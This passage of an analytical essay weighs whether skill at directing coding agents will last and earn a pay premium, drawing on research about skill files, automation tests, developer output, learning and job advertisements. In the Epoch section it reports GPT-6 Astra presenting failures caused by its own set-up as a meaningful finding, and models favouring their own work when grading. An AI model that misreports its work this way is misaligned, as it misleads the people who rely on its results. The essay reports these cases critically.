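Without such a test, the same sort of rewriting makes skill files worse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models rewrite expert skill files for thirty rounds. Each round, the model received only the latest version and a one-sentence topic, and was told to find problems and improve the text. Agents running on the same models then used the rewritten files. On SkillsBench, their success rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty.

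Rewriting a file thirty times without testing it isn't sensible, but about half the loss came from the first rewrite, which people often ask for. On a set of medical calculations, the models answered 89.7% of questions correctly with the original files, 78.7% after thirty rewrites, and 81.1% with no file.

To find out what had gone missing, the researchers asked each model to write ten skill files on the same topic without reading the expert's. They then split the expert's file into items, such as a step or a command, and counted how many of the ten mentioned each one. If all ten mentioned an item, the model could supply it without the expert, and if none did, it probably came from the expert alone.

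After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items the model could produce without the expert had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items only the expert had supplied. Restoring the lost expert items recovered most of the lost success on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items. A language model judged which items had survived, and a second model that repeated part of the judging found nearly the same gap.

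The shop's instruction file shows how this could happen. A model asked to tidy it up has read thousands of files that warn against unnecessary refactoring, and none that mention accountants running `old_tax/` every month. The line about the accountants therefore looks like an oddity to cut, even though it is the only line the model couldn't replace by searching the web. `claude doctor` and automatic note-keeping might cause the same loss. Guo and colleagues tested neither, and Anthropic does advise people to devote most of the file to such oddities, but users would be wise to read what these features delete.

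Better tools can help protect this knowledge. When Guo and colleagues had a program mark the items that only the expert had supplied and add a note telling the agent to include them in its plan, the success rate rose by 4.8 points with no change to the wording. The program found these items by subtraction, so the expert still had to supply them.

Agents can also find more private facts than they used to. If the accountants once explained their monthly routine in an email, an agent that can search the company's email may find it, and supplying that fact then takes no special skill. This only works for facts that somebody wrote down. A shop's staff may all know that one supplier's stock figures are usually a day late without anyone having recorded it.

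Some of the information an agent needs doesn't exist yet. Suppose a customer pays half the price with a gift voucher and then returns the goods. The shop could refund everything in money, or restore the voucher and refund the rest in money. If nobody has thought about this case, the agent can't look up the answer, and somebody has to decide.

### Decisions someone must answer for

Deciding well takes judgement, and models could in principle come to have as much of it as people do, but in late 2026 it was still one of their weak points. The clearest evidence comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which Epoch AI graded models on its staff's regular work by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis,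 than at open-ended work.

Two of the failures show a lack of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, although its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

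An experienced researcher would probably have caught the first mistake at once, and a designer the second, without any special knowledge of agents. Hong and colleagues point out that a result that meets 65% of the standards still fails the task, because a person has to find and fix the rest.

Three weeks later Epoch published a second round. By Hong's account, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a hired contractor at one task, analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points from one release to the next, so these weaknesses may not last. Epoch has already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that job.

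In the second round, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to delegate the reviewing too. Claude Code can now start verifier agents that grade work against a scoring guide, and a lead agent can choose how many workers a task needs, as one did in Xue and colleagues' experiment with contracts. These features let a model plan much of its own supervision. But if the verifier misses the same flaws as the model that did the work, as two copies of the same model well might, it will approve the crowded chart. For now, somebody with taste has to write the scoring guide and check a sample of the results.

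OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's agents, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), fit the same pattern. Agents finished 46% of research tasks unaided in October, double the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, where there are known warning signs to look for, about three times their success rate on inference code. OpenAI, quoted by Udinmwen, says "humans are still central to AI development".

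Inventing something new is harder still. Epoch tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never encountered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

Responsibility, unlike judgement, isn't an ability. Suppose a future model makes better decisions about refunds than the shop's manager does. The manager would be sensible to follow its advice, but angry customers and consumer-protection officials would still hold the manager responsible, because an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. However good the models get, people will keep this responsibility as long as the law and ordinary customs stay as they are.

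The need for someone to answer for decisions about software is a poor argument for a distinct skill. A manager can answer for a refund rule without ever having opened a coding agent. The engineer who answers for how the system identifies its users needs to understand user accounts, as engineers always have. The contributions that seem least likely to be replaced by better models are mostly knowledge of the business and willingness to take the blame. Techniques such as prompt tricks and hand-built teams of agents look most like a new craft, but vendors are building them into their tools fastest.

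### Harder tasks

People who think the skill will last reasonably point out that better models are given harder tasks. On this view, the work of arranging things around the model never disappears but moves to tasks at the limit of what the model can do.

Some evidence supports this, including the effort OpenAI's engineers put into their agents' surroundings and the Skill∞ results. On 33 of the Skill∞ tasks, the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time with no skill file, which left little room for any file to help. On 19 others, it never succeeded by itself or with the human files, but it succeeded 30.5% of the time with files optimised by Tao and colleagues' method.

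The arrangement around the model mattered most on the hardest tasks, but an agent made that arrangement, and it did better than the people who had tried. Premise 3 is about whether results will keep depending on what the *user* arranges, and on these tasks the evidence so far is mixed. Agents are learning to build their own support where an automatic test exists, but without one, as with the voucher refund, they still need a person to tell them what a good result would be.

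A workaround that will disappear can still be worth learning if it lasts long enough. Suppose a technique takes ten hours to learn and saves one hour a week. It saves time overall only if it stays useful for more than ten weeks. The user loses two hours if a new release makes it redundant after eight weeks, and gains sixteen if it lasts half a year. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so eight weeks is a reasonable guess. A user could reasonably wait for the vendor to make the workaround unnecessary.

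The time spent writing down a private fact is easier to justify. Noting that the accountants use `old_tax/` takes a minute, and the note stays useful with every new model until the accountants change their software.

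## Whether the skill would earn a premium

Premise 4 is that skill with agents stays scarce enough to bring a reward. One such reward is what economists call a premium, the extra pay that people with an ability get over otherwise similar people without it. Another is standing, as when colleagues bring one person all the hard problems. A technique can save an engineer an hour a week for years and add nothing to her salary, because everyone who might take her job uses it too.

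### What a premium requires

To earn a premium, an ability has to raise output that somebody values, be scarce compared with the number of employers who want it, and be hard to copy into a shared file or a product.

Suppose an engineer at the online shop discovers a sentence for the instruction file that stops agents from following outdated conventions. For a week, only she knows it. Then she adds it to the shared file, the whole team benefits, and the shop has no reason to pay her more next year. Her colleague can look at a change of 2,000 lines and pick out the thirty that will charge some customers twice. He can't put that skill in a file, because he doesn't know which lines matter until he sees them. If few people can do this and wrong charges cost a lot, another employer will offer him more money.

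### More code than software

Agents help programmers produce more code, but employers and customers want working software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

They used a matched event study. For each developer who started using an AI tool, they found another who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, but in the same calendar week one year earlier. Fewer people had the tool then, so the comparison group contains fewer people who were quietly using it too. The researchers then compared the two groups' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table shows how much each kind of tool raised it:

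| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working beside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | can't make releases | about 30% |

With all three kinds of tool, developers would change an estimated 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases (versions packaged for people to use). These totals combine separate estimates, so no single group of developers showed the whole gain.

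Nobody assigned the tools at random, and people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy project. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Adopting Docker was associated with 23% more commits, so enthusiasm for a new project could explain part of the gain from agents, but not most of it. The study can't measure code quality, and it mostly misses companies' private, in-house software.

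Customers gained less than developers did. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together collected about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps aren't very good, or people have no more time for apps than before. In both cases, being able to produce another app quickly isn't worth much by itself.

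### Ten times the code

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. People still do much of the work needed to turn code into software, such as reviewing it, integrating it and deciding when it is ready. How much this limits output depends on whether extra code can make up for missing human effort.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI output becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, the elasticity is roughly the percentage by which producers increase the AI output they use per hour of human effort. An elasticity of zero means the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like wheels and bicycle frames, while a very high one means either can replace the other, like two brands of petrol. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

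A simplified version of their formula has two equally weighted inputs:

final output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Both inputs and final output start at 1. If AI output rises to 10, the bracket equals 0.0005 + 0.5 = 0.5005, and final output is 1.26. If human effort then doubles, the bracket equals 0.0005 + 0.0625 = 0.063, and final output is 2.51.

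| AI output | Human effort | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

A tenfold increase in AI output raises final output by about a quarter, and a hundredfold increase raises it by almost exactly the same amount. More AI output also makes human effort much more valuable. Doubling that effort adds 21% to final output when AI output is scarce, but 99% when there is ten times as much.

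The estimated weight on the AI output is 0.75 rather than a half, which raises 1.26 to 1.59 and 2.51 to 3.15. The researchers fitted both numbers to the autocomplete results alone and assumed they are the same at every stage, from lines of code to releases. If lines of code rise by 228%, the formula predicts that files rise by 54%, commits by 30%, pull requests by 19%, projects by 13% and releases by 9%. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, though the researchers call the exercise suggestive. The exercise also holds human effort fixed, whereas a developer who types less can spend more time reviewing.

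The formula fits agents less well. Those that work beside a developer produce far more files, commits and pull requests than it predicts, probably because they help with those stages directly. The bottleneck has therefore moved from writing code towards reviewing and releasing it. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as agents improve.

### Which abilities would pay

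On these estimates, getting more code out of agents is worth almost nothing once code is plentiful. Someone who can run a dozen agents but reviews no faster than anyone else would therefore gain little from the extra code, as the limit on one person's attention also suggests. Abilities that add to the human input should earn a premium, such as catching serious mistakes quickly, fitting changes into a large system and choosing features that customers will use. Most of these are engineering judgement or domain expertise, which already seem to explain much of the difference between users.

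One part of the supposed new skill, building good automatic checks, should also earn a premium. These checks reduce the human effort that each change needs, so an hour of reviewing covers more code. In the formula, this is equivalent to adding human effort. An engineer who can build such checks for a neglected codebase should therefore be valuable, provided that few others can and that agents don't soon learn to do it themselves.

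Agents may also shrink the relative differences between developers. After adopting agents, the developers who had made the fewest commits, about 0.4 a week, increased their own commits by 217%. The most active quarter, who had made about 21 a week, increased theirs by 62%. The most active developers still added far more commits, roughly 13 a week compared with fewer than one, but they went from making about 50 times as many commits as the least active to about 26 times as many. Less active developers aren't necessarily less able, so this is weak evidence about skill, but it suggests that agents don't multiply everybody's output by the same factor.

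### How many people could supply it

If using agents well took years of practice, people who started early would have a rare skill to sell. Demirer and colleagues looked for such an advantage among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. After an initial burst, these developers' extra output held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same for months, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that most of the later gains came from better models rather than users' learning.

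By that account, a developer who starts today gets most of what the early users have. But counting commits could miss other kinds of learning, such as getting better at rejecting bad code.

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) found that 84% of surveyed practitioners were confident that they could acquire the skills to use generative AI tools effectively. They may be wrong, as developers in METR's first trial were confident about a speedup that hadn't happened. Still, few people seem to regard the skill as out of reach, so many will probably try to learn it.

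Building agents may be different. In *Software developers are becoming agent builders* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after open standards such as MCP, says she doesn't see enough engineers learning to build agent systems, control what they can do and trace their failures. This is the impression of one person whose job is to promote the field. A company can also need engineers to build agents into its products without paying more for skill at using Claude Code.

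Agents also make some older abilities less scarce. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* tracks 5,346 developers around the time they first used Claude Code. In the month they adopted it, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. (The starting average is below one because developers wrote no code in some months.) Specialists in a few languages started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who already used many.

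Programmers who earned more for knowing Rust may therefore face competition from Python programmers who can direct an agent to write it. Claude Code probably didn't cause some of the increase, because a person may install it after deciding to start a project in a new language.

Quispe and Xu, who ran that study, don't claim that these developers learned the languages. Their economic model assumes that an agent's work has no value to someone who can't specify what they want and verify the result. If that's right, the scarce ability is judging code in general, including code one couldn't write oneself. They also cite a theory by the economists Ide and Talamàs that AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people when it works on its own and the least knowledgeable when it only assists. Under that theory, the shift from autocomplete to agents should raise the reward for expertise.

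### An experiment on learning with AI

Expertise could also become rarer if using AI keeps people from acquiring it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers, most of whom had at least four years of coding experience. The developers had 35 minutes to do two small tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them and lets a program do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

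The developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

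Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI into six groups, leaving out one whose recording was missing and one who isn't in any group:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
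| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to the AI. But the groups were very small and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

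The trial measured knowledge of one library within minutes of using it, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged some to hand the work to the AI. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) predicts that agents such as Claude Code will affect learning more than the chat assistant did. That seems likely, since an agent's user doesn't even have to paste in the code, but the trial didn't test it.

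### Whether agents use up the expertise they need

The trial supports one step of a longer argument:

1. Directing an agent well requires the ability to judge its work.
2. People acquire that ability by writing code, making mistakes and fixing them.
3. Agents take over the writing and the fixing.
4. Fewer people will therefore become good judges of code, and those who already are will be able to charge more.

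Osmani makes a large part of this argument in *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026). He attributes his own judgement to thousands of small experiences of debugging, reviewing and living with designs that turned out badly. He warns that for an engineer three years into a career, "plausible code may arrive faster than your ability to judge it". He adds that a task without mistakes teaches little, because nobody stops to ask what went wrong.

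He replies that people can practise on purpose. He advises new engineers to form a theory before they prompt, predict what might fail, read the changes, and occasionally solve a problem by hand. They can also ask the agent to teach them as it works. Anthropic notes that Claude Code and ChatGPT have modes designed for learning. Judging by the developers who asked questions in the trial, such habits may not take much time.

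The reply is good advice but a less convincing forecast. Osmani himself thinks most people don't ask the agent to teach them, partly because of pressure to ship quickly. Employers also have a weak incentive to insist on it. If the online shop lets a junior engineer work slowly for two years so that she learns to judge code, a competitor can then hire her at full salary without having paid for her training. Agents make this old problem worse, because the shop now gives up more output by letting her work slowly.

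The argument's last step is another weak point, because a shortage raises pay only while employers still need the ability. If models become reliable reviewers, good human judges of code could become rarer and less valuable, like people who can repair mechanical typewriters. The models' recent gains in taste and in grading work make this plausible, although in late 2026 they still approved too much of their own work. Experienced engineers look well placed for at least a few years. The prospect is less certain for someone starting now, because nobody can predict what the market will be like when she finishes her training.

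### Job advertisements and pay

The best salary figures come from job advertisements. Hatton and Lowney report in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* that employers posted more than 86,000 jobs in 2025 that mentioned skills related to AI agents. The median advertised salary was $153,000, compared with $141,000 for jobs that mentioned any AI skill and $125,000 for information technology jobs in general.

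The 22% pay gap between jobs involving agents and other technology jobs is probably not a premium for skill with agents. Most of the jobs involve building agents, not using them to write software. About 30% of these advertisements came from the thousand largest American companies, which place only 12% of advertisements overall, and large companies tend to pay more. Hatton and Lowney compare medians without adjusting for the employer, the place or the experience required. They also think skill with agents could lose its special value and become part of most jobs, as skill with email did.

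According to Revelio Labs' *In the Age of Vibe Coding, How Much Do Programming Skills Still Matter?* (2025), programming skills still carry the highest salary premium in job postings, although fewer postings mention them. Pay is growing fastest for applied AI skills, which turn AI into products and ways of working. This is consistent with employers paying for people who can do something useful with AI, but the category is too broad to show whether skill with coding agents earns a premium of its own.

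Job advertisements also show which engineers employers want. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that American postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and June 2026, while all postings fell by 7%. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. Software postings are still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

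These figures are consistent with a growing demand for experienced people who can work with agents, and also with the erosion argument, since companies that hire mostly senior engineers train few new ones. But they contain no pay data, and many other things changed over the same period. A job with AI in its title may involve developing AI models and have little to do with using an agent.

Employers claim more than the measurements show. By April 2026 more than 47% of Indeed's software postings mentioned AI, and Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, said employers will pay more for people trained to work with it, as Fortune (2026) reported. That share is high for a scarce skill, however. Once most advertisements ask for a skill, candidates need it to get an interview, but it no longer earns them more than the other candidates.

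In Beijing, jobs with more exposure to generative AI paid extra where few people competed for them, according to *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026). The extra pay disappeared as competition approached the average, and in the most crowded fields the more exposed jobs paid less. The study isn't specific to programming, and it measures how exposed a job is to AI, not how well the worker uses it. But it is better evidence on the effect of crowding than anything that exists for coding agents.

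The evidence on pay is therefore thin. A proper measurement would compare the salaries of programmers with the same experience, in the same city and kind of company, after testing how well each uses agents. The published figures fall far short of this. They support a premium for building AI products and for experience, but leave open whether skill with a coding agent earns anything extra.

### What performance reviews reward

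Companies have found it hard to decide what to reward. Amazon ranked staff by how much they used its AI coding platform, in an internal table called Kirorank. Some employees gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, at Amazon's expense, and the company shut it down, as Tilo (2026) recounts in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

In October 2026 Amazon revised its description of the software engineer's role to put the outcome above the choice of tools. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces the change. The company's engineering leaders decided not to define good AI practice, because any definition would probably look outdated within a year. If one of the largest employers of programmers can't define the skill in a way that lasts longer than that, it will struggle to pay for it consistently.

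Amazon still tracks measures such as tokens used and code changes made, though its leaders wrote in a memo that everyone knows "how deeply flawed these metrics are". They still think engineers should consider them when planning their careers, because heavy use has gone along with better results. They report that the teams that embraced AI most are delivering more and that others are falling behind, but the best teams may have been the first to adopt it. The leaders don't say whether the figures affect formal reviews or promotions. They do tell engineers that explaining where AI doesn't help their work demonstrates the judgement the company wants, which rewards knowledge of the work as much as skill with the tool.

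Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades its employees on AI in annual reviews but gives no credit for time saved. This is consistent with the gap between code and finished software, because saved time is valuable to an employer only if it leads to something else.

For the skill to earn a premium, managers also have to be able to see it. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), which draws on a survey commissioned by the software company monday.com, reports that managers in Singapore find it hard to tell whose thinking lies behind a piece of work and how much of it AI did. An engineer who steered an agent away from five bad designs may hand in the same code as a colleague whose agent got it right the first time, and both will get the same rating unless somebody looks at their sessions with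 the agents.

### Whether the reward goes to people or to firms

Much of what makes agents work well stays with the company. Suppose an engineer spends three months giving the online shop's old codebase good tests, clear boundaries and a short, accurate instruction file, and the output of all ten engineers rises by 30%. The shop would keep most of that gain if she left, so it has little reason to raise her pay to match what she added. Another company would pay her for the ability to do it again, so her reward depends on how many other people could do the same job and whether that company can recognise that she can.

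Research on companies partly supports the idea that preparation matters more than individual talent. Liguori (2026), in *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, describes a pilot with 50 Amazon teams in which those that deliberately changed how they worked deployed software more often. Faster coding moved the delays to review, decisions and sharing what people had learned. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, similarly concludes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that AI strengthens whatever an organisation already has, so good internal tools and rules produce good results, while badly run teams get more of their existing problems. Both speakers report associations, and well-run companies also attract good engineers, so the effects of preparation and talent are hard to separate.

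Firms may not keep the reward for long either. If all online shops prepare their codebases equally well, they will compete on price or features, and their customers will get most of the benefit. A firm with years of good tests and records has an advantage only until agents can write them for its competitors. Agents can already do this where success is easy to test.

People who work for themselves are the exception, because they own both the ability and the codebase. A freelancer who delivers in two days what clients expect to take ten can charge for ten days until other freelancers lower their prices. Someone who builds and sells an app alone keeps everything it earns. But almost nobody uses thousands of the new apps, which suggests that the hard part for most of these people is finding something customers want.
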